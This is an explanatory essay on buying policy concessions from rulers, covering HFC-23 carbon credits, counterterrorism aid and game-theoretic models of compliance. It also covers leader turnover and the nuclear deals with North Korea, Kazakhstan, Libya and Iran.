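The scheme may have done less harm than its critics believed. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports on an analysis of 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. Some factories produced more waste than their caps covered and burned it all, so they earned no credits for part of what they destroyed. The analysis found that these uncredited reductions nearly cancelled out the undeserved credits. If so, the caps protected the climate fairly well on average, though buyers still paid many times what the work cost.

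### Counterterrorism aid

The other version of the baseline problem, in which the ruler gains by never finishing, is a common worry about military aid. Suppose a government receives $50 million a year for as long as an armed group is active on its territory. If its leader values next year's dollar at 90 cents, as in the earlier examples, the aid is worth $500 million today, and defeating the group would end it. The leader therefore has a reason to fight only hard enough to look like a good ally and keep the group from taking the capital.

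Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, analyses this bargain as a game between the United States, the host government and the terrorist group. Bapat concludes that American military aid is a poor way to get host governments to disarm such groups, though it can help stop governments from giving in to them. An American leader who mainly fears that the host will fall or make a deal with the group may therefore keep paying, knowing the group will survive.

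The temptation should be strongest for a ruler with a small coalition, because the aid goes to a few officers and officials, while most of the people the terrorists kill are outside the coalition. In *Of Terrorism and Revenue*, Boutton (2019) found that American aid was associated with more terrorism in personalist regimes, which are dictatorships where one leader holds power, rather than a party or an army.

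This evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. The United States sends more aid where it expects terrorism to get worse, which would produce the same association. Personalist rulers also tend to keep their armies weak and divided for fear of a coup, so their campaigns may fail even when they want to win. A buyer can't easily tell whether a ruler is unable to win or unwilling to, and both kinds of ruler have good reason to say they are unable.

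### What the remedies cost

To guard against a ruler who enlarges the danger, buyers usually fix the baseline at a date before anyone expected to be paid. The HFC-23 scheme used records from 2000 to 2004, which stopped factories from earning credits on waste above their old levels. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, so the buyer pays for improvements that would have happened anyway, and the seller has to avoid improving in order to collect.

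Paying for reductions from past levels is also unfair to those who behaved well. Changshu Haike had cut its waste to 1.64 per cent before the scheme began, so it could earn only a little over half as much per tonne of refrigerant as a factory that had stayed at 3 per cent. Governments that expect such deals may put off voluntary restraint, because a ruler who gives up a weapons programme a year before the buyers arrive gets nothing.

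A buyer can set the baseline lower than the seller's past record, as Carbon Market Watch proposed. This saves money and removes most of the reward for delay, but the buyer has to know roughly what compliance costs. If credits in the example had sold for $5 instead of $16, the factory would have earned about $1.2 million under the 0.2 per cent ceiling, less than the $1.8 million cost of burning the gas, and would have gone back to releasing it.

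Calel suggests replacing credits for such gases with direct payments for their destruction from an international fund. NRDC, an American environmental group, also wanted to end the overpayment in *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23*. A fund that covered the factory's costs would have spent $1.8 million, compared with the $56 million spent through the market. However, governments would have to put taxpayers' money into the fund, whereas companies bought the credits willingly. Covering the cost of the work also isn't enough for a ruler if members of the winning coalition lose by it.

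Paying in stages limits how much the buyer can lose at once, and the transparency initiative suggests that donors can do it. But equal instalments can fail when the last stage costs the ruler's supporters the most. Suppose a ruler is to receive $100 million for closing a weapons programme in four stages. The first three cost the ruler's supporters $5 million each, and the last, when the generals hand over the weapons, costs them $60 million. With four instalments of $25 million, the ruler can collect $75 million for stages that cost supporters $15 million, and then stop. The last instalment has to be more than $60 million, so the ruler must wait for most of the money and trust the buyer to pay it. Every stage also needs an inspection, and a dispute over any of them can hold up the rest.

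The buyer can pay for each year in which the danger is absent, so that a ruler isn't rewarded for never finishing. In the counterterrorism example, the $50 million would continue after the group's defeat and stop if the group came back. The buyer would then be paying indefinitely for a problem that no longer exists, which is hard to explain to voters. The buyer also needs a way to tell that the problem is gone.

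HFC-23 shows how difficult that can be, even with good instruments. Governments now have to control the gas under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's technical advisers (TEAP), puts reported emissions and other known sources at 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes a year. Atmospheric measurements imply about 14,000, and the advisers cannot explain the difference. A buyer who paid every country for low emissions would know that something was wrong but not which country's payment to stop.

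Irreversible acts avoid many of these difficulties. Once a ruler has destroyed missiles or shipped uranium abroad, the buyer does not need to monitor them for the next twenty years, and the ruler cannot demand payment for them again. The buyer still has to check for a second stockpile, and the ruler's scientists still know how to replace what was given up.

A ruler will charge more to destroy a programme than to freeze it temporarily, because destroying it permanently gives up bargaining power. After a freeze, the ruler can resume the programme if the buyer stops paying. After destroying it, the ruler has nothing left to withhold and depends on the buyer's word, so a sensible ruler will want most of the money first. The buyer then risks paying for destruction that never happens, unless something else holds both sides to the deal.

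## How to keep both sides to the bargain

Neither the ruler nor the buyer can count on a court to enforce the bargain, so it lasts only if each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. That expectation depends mostly on what happens after someone cheats.

### Why repeating the deal helps

Researchers often analyse such promises with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, use a standard version with the payoffs below. (Alastair Smith also co-wrote the models of aid-for-policy deals.)

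| What happens in a year | One side's payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats while the other side cooperates | T = 4 (the temptation) |
| Both cooperate | R = 3 (the reward) |
| Both cheat | P = 2 (the punishment) |
| It cooperates while the other side cheats | 1 |

Here R is the reward for cooperating, not revenue. If the two sides deal only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A side that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

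Repetition changes this if each side refuses ever to cooperate again after the other has cheated. A side that always cooperates gets R every year. With δ as the weight it gives to next year relative to this year, that stream is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A side that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. A ruler who values next year's dollar at 90 cents is well above it. But if the same ruler has only an even chance of being in office next year, that dollar is worth about 45 cents, which is below the threshold, so the ruler will cheat.

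A single year in which cheating is unusually rewarding can be enough to end cooperation, and handing a ruler ten years' money at once creates such a year. McGillivray and Smith calculate that if cheating is worth 10 in one year instead of 4, the threshold for that year rises to 0.875.

The deal also must have no known end date. Suppose both sides know that it expires after ten years. The ruler has nothing to lose by cheating in the tenth year, so the buyer won't pay that year. The ruler then has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

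The threat is hard to believe because once both sides are getting 2 a year, either could propose starting again at 3, and the other would want to accept. A ruler who expects the buyer to forgive a violation has less reason to comply.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

A government that uses leader-specific punishment refuses to cooperate with a leader who cheated, and resumes cooperation once that leader is gone. McGillivray and Smith noticed that American presidents often distinguish between a country's leaders and its people, and they worked out what would happen if governments acted on that distinction. In March 1999, for example, as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, President Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with Yugoslavia's people and was acting against its leaders.

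In their model, the leaders of two countries play the prisoners' dilemma each year. The citizens of each country see the result and either keep their leader or pay a cost, K, to replace him or her. Cheating by a leader ends cooperation for as long as that leader stays. If the citizens keep the cheat, they get P every year from then on. Replacing the cheat costs them K once but restores R. They will do it if

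K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value today of all the cooperation they would otherwise lose. With the payoffs above and δ at 0.9, it comes to 9.

Leaders who expect to be replaced have more to lose than their countries do. Let Ψ be the value of a year in office. A leader who cooperates receives R + Ψ every year. One who cheats receives T + Ψ this year and is then an ordinary citizen, who shares the benefits of the cooperation that the next leader restores but no longer has the office. Cooperating is better when

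δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + Ψ − R)

If Ψ is 4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and if Ψ is 10, it falls to about 0.09. Leaders who value their jobs enough can therefore keep agreements even if they care little about the future. But both conditions have to hold, and when δ is 0.2, citizens would give up no more than 0.25 to replace a cheat, so removing a leader has to be very easy.

In the model, voters may want their leader to cheat, because the country keeps the gain and can then restore cooperation by electing someone else. They will remove the leader for that reason, even if they wanted the cheating. McGillivray and Smith regard this explanation as an advantage over earlier theories, which assumed that voters punish broken promises without explaining why. The punishment is also more believable than a permanent boycott, because it can end when voters replace the leader.

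Direct evidence is scarce, because leaders who expect to lose their jobs for cheating rarely cheat. McGillivray and Smith instead point to relations that recover when a leader leaves office. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. They offered money and trade again when he died in 1999, although his son Abdullah made few, if any, real policy changes.

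Jordan is a discouraging example for buyers because eight years of punishment neither removed the king nor changed the policy, and the Gulf states then resumed support without getting the concession. Giving each new leader a fresh start also creates a loophole, because a ruling family or junta could replace its leader and keep cheating.

### Why small-coalition rulers escape

Citizens of a democracy can replace a leader by voting. Those who live under a small-coalition ruler may have to risk their lives in an uprising or a civil war, so K is far above the limit and the ruler stays in office. McGillivray and Smith contrast Saddam Hussein, who survived a lost war and years of crippling sanctions, with George Bush, who won the war and then lost an election after a slight economic slowdown.

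The lower threshold applies only if the citizens of both countries can easily replace their leaders. If either leader is hard to remove, cooperation again requires a δ of at least 0.5. In a typical aid-for-policy deal, the buyer is a democracy and the seller isn't, so leader-specific punishment works only as well as punishing the country as a whole, although it can allow relations to resume after an autocrat dies.

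A ruler's own supporters could remove a ruler who cheats on the agreement at much less risk than the public could, especially in a junta or a ruling party whose members can meet and agree on a successor. A ruler with a large selectorate is safer from removal, because supporters there have more to fear from a change of leader. Even officers in a junta will punish cheating only if they lose something when the buyer stops paying, so a buyer who wants them to enforce the deal has to make sure some of the gain reaches them.

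McGillivray and Smith (2005), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, extended the model to cases where leaders choose how much to cooperate and their partners can't see exactly what they have done. Each side has to decide how bad the evidence must look before it stops cooperating. If it is too strict, it punishes honest partners for errors in the evidence, and if it is too lenient, it invites small violations. Leaders whom citizens can easily replace have more reason to avoid anything that might look like a violation, so they can credibly promise larger policy changes and they break their promises less often. Agreements with leaders who are hard to replace have to be more modest, and if cooperation breaks down, relations can stay bad until the leader leaves office.

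A buyer dealing with a small-coalition ruler may do better paying for a limited concession that is easy to observe, such as closing one known site, than for a sweeping promise that neither side can measure.

### The case for trusting a paid ruler

Small-coalition rulers also have good reason to keep these bargains, because the people who decide whether to comply are the ones who receive the money. If a dictator breaks an agreement and loses $50 million a year that was going to 1,000 supporters, each of them loses $50,000 a year. Most American voters, by contrast, would barely notice the loss if their president broke a trade deal.

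The two thresholds show how far this can make up for the missing threat of removal. The first can also be written with the cheat's yearly loss as a separate term:

(T − R)/[(T − R) + (R − P)]

The threshold for easily replaced leaders is the same, with Ψ in place of R − P. Losing payments worth 4 a year therefore deters cheating as much as losing an office worth 4 a year, so a ruler who badly needs the money can be as reliable as a democrat who badly wants to be re-elected.

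Keeping the ruler to the bargain requires a payment well above the minimum price. Suppose a ruler needs $5 million a year to compensate supporters for a concession that must be repeated every year. If the buyer pays exactly $5 million, the ruler is no better off than with no deal, so he loses nothing if he takes the first payment, cheats, and the payments stop.

For a yearly payment A, a yearly cost of compliance c and n years before the buyer discovers cheating, a ruler who complies keeps A − c every year, while a cheat keeps the whole of A for n years and then gets nothing. Complying is at least as good when

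A ≥ c/δⁿ

The table gives the smallest yearly payment that keeps this ruler complying with the agreement. The first row is for a secure ruler with δ at 0.9, and the second is for a ruler with only an even chance of surviving each year.

| Ruler | Buyer discovers cheating after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure (δ = 0.9) | $5.6 million | $6.9 million | $8.5 million |
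| Insecure (δ = 0.45) | $11.1 million | $55 million | $271 million |

A buyer can cheaply keep a secure ruler compliant, even with slow inspections. Long-lasting autocrats therefore tend to be cheaper to keep compliant than elected leaders, who usually leave office sooner. A ruler who expects a coup may cost more than the buyer would consider paying, unless the buyer can discover cheating almost at once.

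If a concession has to last, the ruler or the coalition has to receive more than the minimum price, because the threat of withdrawing the extra money works only if the ruler values what it buys. Paying the minimum in cash and spending the rest on independent clinics is sensible on moral grounds, but cutting off the clinics wouldn't worry the ruler. The larger payment leaves the ruler more secure than without the deal, and the buyer has to accept that harm.

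If a rival donor would replace the lost payments, the ruler has much less to lose by cheating. Even though cheating doesn't put the ruler at risk of removal, the fear of losing the payments should be enough to secure compliance when they are generous, the ruler has few other sources of money and the buyer can detect cheating quickly. Without those conditions, a small-coalition ruler has little reason to keep a promise that hurts the coalition.

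### Which governments obey aid conditions

The best evidence on whether governments keep their side of the bargain comes from the World Bank, which attaches conditions to its aid and records whether recipients meet them. Girod and Tobin (2016) point out in *Take the Money and Run* that many strategically important governments comply and many unimportant ones do not. This is evidence against the view that governments comply when donors enforce the conditions, and that donors enforce them only against countries they can risk upsetting.

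Girod and Tobin argue that a government also considers how compliance will affect its main sources of income, such as foreign investment and revenue from natural resources. World Bank records from 1964 to 2010 strongly support this. The two conclude that donors can sometimes secure compliance for reasons unrelated to the promise of more aid.

Foreign investment probably gives a ruler a reason to keep an agreement, while oil income probably makes it easier to break one. A company deciding whether to build a factory may see a broken agreement as a warning about how the government will treat investors, but a trader buying oil has less reason to care. So a ruler who wants foreign investment may keep a promise even if the next aid payment is small, while one with plenty of oil may break it even if the payment is large.

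These results support the idea that rulers protect their income, but they don't show that small-coalition rulers in particular are reliable. The Bank also keeps the compliance records itself, and it may judge compliance generously if it wants to keep lending.

The threat to stop paying seems to matter. *Examining the Effect of IMF Conditionality* covers 427 loan agreements between the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and 74 resource-rich developing countries from 1980 to 2019. Borrowers were more likely to pass laws creating funds to manage their resource revenue when the loan conditions emphasised fiscal reform, and especially when the IMF could credibly threaten to suspend the loan. But passing a law is fairly easy, and a ruler can still raid the fund afterwards.

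### What happens when the ruler changes

A payment that keeps one ruler compliant may not work on the next, whose supporters may be different people with different interests. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, explains why this should be less of a problem in democracies. Democratic leaders need very large coalitions, so many of the same people are likely to have supported both a leader and their successor. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a new leader who wants to change policy. South Africa remained in the International Criminal Court, for example, because its courts ruled that the government could not leave without parliament's approval.

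Coalition size could greatly affect how many supporters two successive leaders share. If each leader drew 10 million supporters at random from an electorate of 20 million, they would share about 5 million. If each drew 1,000, they would probably share none. Real coalitions are not random, and a new general may keep most of the old officers, but large coalitions are still likely to overlap much more than small ones.

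Votes in the UN General Assembly fit this argument. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, found that a country is more likely to move towards or away from the United States after a change of leader, especially if the leader's coalition is small. The move tends to be back towards a neutral position. This helps a buyer when an opposing ruler has just lost power, but hurts one that had persuaded the old ruler to take an unusually friendly line.

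A change in a ruler's supporters seems to matter more than a change of ruler alone. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that a country's UN votes shift when a new leader relies on different groups in society, and that the shift is larger in nondemocracies. A buyer should therefore worry more about a coup by a rival faction than about a dictator's chosen heir taking over.

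Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test from UN votes to military alliances, economic sanctions and trade, using data on leader changes from 1918 to 2018. In all four areas, policy was more likely to change when the new leader had different supporters. For alliances, UN votes and sanctions, democracies were at least as consistent as nondemocracies and often more so. The effect of new supporters on sanctions depends partly on which countries are in the data. They made little difference when the United States was included, because it imposes many sanctions and rarely changes course.

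Trade was the exception, since democracies also changed their trade when a leader with different supporters took office. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith 2004) had found that trade stayed fairly constant after a change of leader in large-coalition systems but fell in small-coalition ones. That study covered changes of leader in general, whereas Leeds and Mattes separated leaders with new supporters from the rest, which may explain the difference.

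Economic dependence does not seem to prevent these shifts. *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations* tests whether dependence and other outside pressures, such as threats to a country's security, limit them. The effect of new leaders on UN votes persists across a wide range of conditions, according to a summary from Old Dominion University. This suggests that a new ruler who needs the buyer's money will not automatically honour the old ruler's promises. UN votes are a lenient test, however, because a government can usually change them without losing anything valuable.

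Dreher and Jensen (2013), in *Country or leader?*, found that between 1985 and 2008 governments with new rulers voted with the United States more often on important questions. This is consistent with the United States punishing individual rulers and giving their successors a fresh start. But most governments voted against the United States on these questions, so new rulers who moved towards neutrality would produce a similar pattern.

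By contrast, *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) found that countries' orders for major weapons from their existing suppliers generally did not fall when the leader changed, even in autocracies where one person held most of the power. Mehrl had expected a drop because suppliers could no longer be sure how the country would use the weapons. The study covers 1950 to 2022 and counts a supplier as existing if it had at least one order in the preceding five years. Limiting the analysis to each country's largest suppliers made no real difference. In the most detailed version of the analysis, a change of ruling coalition lowered the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points, which Mehrl considers negligible.

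After Myanmar's army took power in 2021, Russia and China kept supplying weapons. Israel and South Korea had supplied weapons in the previous five years but have not appeared in the records as suppliers since the takeover. Mehrl suggests that suppliers often keep selling to gain influence over the new leadership, though he did not test this.

The difference between votes and weapons may come from what the new ruler gets by continuing. Almost any ruler wants weapons, and suppliers want the sale. A friendly vote at the UN has no such value to a ruler whose supporters dislike the United States. A buyer who wants a deal to outlast the current ruler should therefore pay in something the next coalition would also want, and offer to continue on the same terms as soon as a new ruler takes over.

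### When the buyer breaks its word

Rulers have reason to doubt buyers as well. AidData's *Foreign aid's commitment problem* points out that governments and donors often fail to keep their agreements on how to deliver aid, and researchers know little about why. O'Brien-Udry's *Commitment Problems and the Audience Costs of Free Aid* (2019) finds that the gap between what donors promise and what they deliver tends to be larger in autocracies. It suggests that autocracies are less vulnerable to this problem because their leaders suffer less political damage at home when promised aid fails to arrive.

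A ruler considering a ten-year deal will notice that promised aid often fails to arrive, whatever the reason. This doesn't necessarily mean the donor is at fault, since it may hold money back because a project fell behind or the recipient broke a condition.

Voters' power to replace a leader who breaks an agreement makes a democratic buyer reliable only if voters lose something when the agreement fails. In an earlier example, a concession was worth $20 to each member of the buyer's coalition, which is hardly enough to decide an election. Once the ruler has destroyed the weapons, voters lose nothing and save money if their government stops paying, and they may even approve of breaking a promise to a dictator.

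Budgets add to the risk. Legislatures usually approve spending a year or so at a time, so a president can promise to ask for money in later years but can't guarantee that the legislature will approve it. Elections are a further risk. If a twenty-year deal runs through five presidential elections, and each has a 15 per cent chance of bringing in someone who ends the payments, the payments have only about a 44 per cent chance of surviving all five.

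Mattes argues that American foreign policy is steadier than it looks. President Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal in his first term, but he stayed in NATO, and Congress kept him from lifting sanctions on Russia. But Mattes and Leeds worry that political polarisation could change this, particularly if each party starts undoing what the other has done. The closure of USAID in 2025 shows how quickly an aid programme can end.

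*Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one side may lose an election and its successor has to renegotiate from whatever agreement is in force. The prospect of a new government can make a deal more likely or prevent one, depending on how the governments' interests conflict with each other and with those of the voters. For instance, a ruler who expects a more hostile president next year may settle for less now.

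A ruler is also more likely to cheat if the buyer is unreliable. If the ruler thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that the buyer will stop paying even if the ruler complies, the value of a promised dollar falls from 90 cents to 60 cents. By the formula above, with cheating discovered after one year, the yearly payment needed to keep the ruler honest rises from $5.6 million to $8.3 million. The insecure ruler in the table would need even more.

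Buyers also fail when they keep paying a ruler who cheats. As with UN votes, they may overlook the cheating because the ruler provides something more important, such as a military base. Girod, in *Trump has given quid pro quos a bad rap*, suggests that the United States should treat as few countries as possible as strategically important, so that it can credibly threaten to withdraw aid from the rest. This is good advice for ordinary aid, but when the concession is nuclear restraint, the concession itself makes the country important. A buyer may then prefer a ruler who complies with most of a deal to one who has no deal, and the ruler can cheat a little without losing the money.

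### Instalments, escrow and inspection

Several practical arrangements can reduce the amount of trust that a deal needs. They protect the two sides in different ways.

| Arrangement | How it protects the buyer | How it protects the ruler | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments | Cheating wins only one payment | The ruler can stop when the buyer stops | One large step can still require a lot of trust |
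| Escrow | The ruler gets nothing before acting | The money is already out of the buyer's hands | The buyer has to find the money in advance |
| Reversible flows | The buyer can stop at once | The ruler can resume the activity | Either side can threaten to stop in order to get better terms |
| Third-party inspection | Cheating comes to light sooner | The ruler can disprove false accusations | Inspectors cannot punish anyone |

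Instalments keep the temptation to cheat small in every period. A buyer who owes $100 million can pay $10 million a year for ten years. A ruler who cheats in the first year then gains $10 million but gives up the chance of $90 million more. In the tenth year, though, the ruler can take the last payment and cheat without losing any future ones. The buyer can keep some influence by continuing smaller payments with no fixed end date.

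Some steps are too large to divide, such as handing over the only working warheads. Escrow works better for these steps. The buyer deposits the money with a third party, such as a bank in a neutral country, which releases it when inspectors confirm that the ruler has acted. Before the last stage of the earlier four-stage weapons deal, the buyer could deposit more than the $60 million that this stage costs the generals. The ruler then doesn't have to rely on a future budget vote, and the buyer pays only once the weapons are gone.

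The two sides also have to agree on who gets the money if the ruler fails to comply. If it goes back to the buyer, the buyer has a reason to dispute honest compliance. Sending it to an aid agency instead would remove that incentive. The choice of bank and country also matters, because the ruler will want to know whether the buyer's courts or sanctions could freeze the account. Once the bank has released the money, the ruler no longer has that payment as a reason to comply, so escrow is better for buying a single act than for keeping a danger low for decades.

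A reversible payment for a reversible concession makes more sense when the buyer wants lasting restraint. A buyer might supply fuel or electricity each month for as long as a reactor stays shut. Either side can withdraw its part if the other does, so neither ever has much to gain from breaking the deal by surprise. The drawback is that the reactor still works, so a ruler who wants more money can threaten to restart it at any time.

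Inspection makes all of these work better because it shortens the time between cheating and punishment. In the table of payments, cutting that delay from five years to one saves the buyer $2.9 million a year with the secure ruler and about $260 million a year with the insecure one. A buyer should therefore be willing to spend a good deal on inspectors, especially where a ruler's hold on power is weak. Inspectors from a third country or an international body are more useful than the buyer's own, because the ruler can't as easily dismiss their findings as the buyer's excuse not to pay.

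None of these arrangements protects a ruler from later military action by the buyer. An escrow account can guarantee that the ruler is paid for giving up a weapon. But the ruler may have wanted the weapon to deter an attack, and a buyer's promise never to attack is much harder to guarantee than a payment.

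## What happened when rulers were paid to limit nuclear weapons

Nuclear restraint is unusually hard to buy, because a ruler who agrees to it can lose both the generals' support and protection from invasion. The United States and its partners have still made deals to buy it from North Korea, Kazakhstan, Libya and Iran since the Cold War.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which technicians separate from a reactor's used fuel, or highly enriched uranium, which they usually make with centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check declared sites for both, but finding secret sites is much harder.

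### The freeze in North Korea

By 1994 the United States suspected that North Korea had extracted plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and the Clinton administration had considered bombing the site. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its reactors and plutonium plant and ultimately dismantle them. In return, according to NTI, an American research organisation, it would get two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by 2003. It would also get 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, and then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised formal assurances against a nuclear attack.

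The freeze began at once, but the agreement put off both dismantlement and an inspection of suspected waste sites for at least five years (Congressional Research Service 2001). The inspection might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The buyers were paying for a freeze that North Korea could end, and they could stop building the reactors it was waiting for.

An international consortium called KEDO delivered the oil but struggled to pay for it. *Senate Hearing 105-652*, from the late 1990s, records that KEDO still owed $47 million from earlier years. The U.S. Congress had provided $38 million for the current year, plus $10 million on the condition that other countries gave a similar amount. The next year's request would not cover the oil either.

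American contributions to KEDO rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin 2012). They totaled $403.7 million, or about $50 million for each year of the freeze. South Korea and Japan paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion spent on the reactors. Builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002, the year before both reactors were due.

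IAEA inspectors monitored Yongbyon, and the freeze held for eight years. Two larger reactors that North Korea had been building never ran. But in October 2002 American officials reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Bush administration stopped the oil shipments. By the end of January 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five countries renounce nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

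North Korea later denied the admission, and it had a legitimate grievance about the late reactors. The secret programme was still the more serious breach, because it opened a second route to the bomb while the buyers were paying to close the first. But stopping the oil also lost the United States the freeze at Yongbyon, which was still working. A buyer who discovers partial cheating must either keep paying a ruler who cheats or lose the part of the agreement that the ruler is still honouring.

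### Later deals with North Korea

The Bush administration resumed payments in 2007 under the Six-Party Talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. By the end of 2008 the United States had shipped the 200,000 tons of oil it had promised. Manyin and Nikitin put the cost of the oil at $146 million and the cost of disabling equipment at Yongbyon at another $45 million. The talks collapsed largely because the two sides disagreed over whether inspectors could check suspected sites outside Yongbyon. In 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, left the talks and tested a second bomb.

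The next attempt lasted about six weeks. On 29 February 2012 North Korea announced a halt to nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and agreed to let inspectors monitor the halt in enrichment. The United States announced 240,000 tons of food aid, to be shipped in equal monthly amounts over a year. Sixteen days later North Korea said it would launch a satellite. American negotiators had reportedly warned that they would treat a launch as a violation, because the rocket uses ballistic missile technology. North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April, and the United States suspended the food aid before delivering any.

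The argument over what kind of food to send fits selectorate theory well. North Korea had asked for more than 300,000 tons of rice and grain, which officials can easily sell or hand to supporters. The United States offered products such as corn-soy blends for pregnant women and young children, because officials were less likely to divert them. This was humane, but it made the payment worth little to a ruler who depends on generals.

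The launch marked the hundredth birthday of the country's founder, Kim Il-sung. His grandson Kim Jong-un had inherited power less than three months before the deal and may have needed the display more than the food. This is a guess, since nobody outside Pyongyang knows how Kim decided.

### Kazakhstan's Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,410 strategic nuclear warheads were in Kazakhstan, though Moscow kept control of them. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former Communist Party leader who ruled Kazakhstan until 2019, agreed in 1992 to give them up.

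Kazakhstan finished joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1994, while President Nazarbayev was visiting Washington. During the visit, President Clinton announced that American aid would rise from $91 million in 1993 to more than $311 million in 1994, plus another $85 million for dismantling weapons. That December, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum in Budapest promising to respect Kazakhstan's borders. The last warheads left for Russia in April 1995.

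The United States also bought bomb material outright. In November 1994, under Project Sapphire, American aircraft carried about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly two dozen bombs, from a Kazakh factory to Tennessee. Kazakhstan received about $25 million in cash and goods for it.

Nobody broke this bargain. Compliance was easy to check because the warheads and uranium left the country. Once they were gone, Kazakhstan could not take them back if it later wanted more money. The bargain also hurt few people in the winning coalition. No Kazakh general could have fired the missiles, so the generals lost little power by giving them up. Nazarbayev wanted Western companies to invest in the country's oil, and keeping the warheads would have put that at risk.

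Many Kazakhs wanted the weapons gone too. The Soviet military had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk, and protests helped close the site in 1991. Kazakhstan might therefore have given up the warheads for less money, or for none. Some of the American money helped cover the cost of dismantling weapons, so it was not a side payment. The uranium purchase is a stronger example because Kazakhstan could have kept the material under inspection or looked for another buyer.

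### Libya's return to world trade

Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was years away from a working weapon. An American aircraft took away the most sensitive documents and parts in January 2004, and a ship took much of the remaining equipment in March, with IAEA inspectors checking the work.

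The buyers gave Libya access to trade instead of cash. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and American oil companies returned. Libya itself had agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, before the UN lifted its own sanctions in September 2003.

Libyan officials soon complained that the rewards were slow to arrive. In November 2009 they held back a last shipment of highly enriched uranium from a research reactor. Leaked American diplomatic cables show that Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam linked the delay to Libya's disappointment with what it had received. Libya let the uranium go a month later, giving up one of the last things it could withhold.

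Gaddafi kept the nuclear part of the 2003 deal for over seven years, but the government that replaced him found chemical weapons he had never declared. In March 2011 his troops advanced on rebels in Benghazi, and the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Western aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October. The intervention did not break the deal, because Gaddafi had obtained no binding promise against it, but other rulers are unlikely to find that reassuring.

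Accounts differ on why Gaddafi agreed in 2003. American officials gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq that March. Martin Indyk, a diplomat under Clinton, replied that Libya had been ready to discuss its weapons in secret talks as early as 1999. *Who "Won" Libya?* (Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, 2005) credits a mixture of force and diplomacy, and stresses that the United States and Britain asked for a change of policy, not regime. If this is right, Gaddafi gave up his programme partly in return for an unwritten promise of safety.

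### The Iran deal and the American withdrawal

Iran negotiated an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that froze most of its nuclear programme from January 2014. At that point Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for as many as eight bombs if it enriched the material further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*.

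In return, Iran could bring home $700 million a month from its own oil sales. This matches the $4.2 billion over six months that an American official described to the Senate Banking Committee as part of "limited, temporary, and reversible relief". The interim agreement lasted two years, so at that rate Iran recovered nearly $17 billion.

The governments finished the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. Before it got sanctions relief, Iran had to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and disable the core of an unfinished reactor. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done so, and most of the nuclear sanctions ended that day. The deal lengthened the time Iran would have needed to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

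The sanctions relief released Iran's own money, which had been frozen in foreign banks, although critics often described it as a payment of $100 billion. A State Department official told Congress that about half of the money was already committed to debts and other obligations, Ynetnews reported. Jacob Lew, then US treasury secretary, had also estimated that Iran could freely use only about $50 billion, according to The Fiscal Times. In *Testimony of Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew*, he put Iran's lost oil revenue since 2012 at more than $160 billion. The governments buying Iran's compliance spent almost nothing from their own budgets, but they gave up much of their economic pressure.

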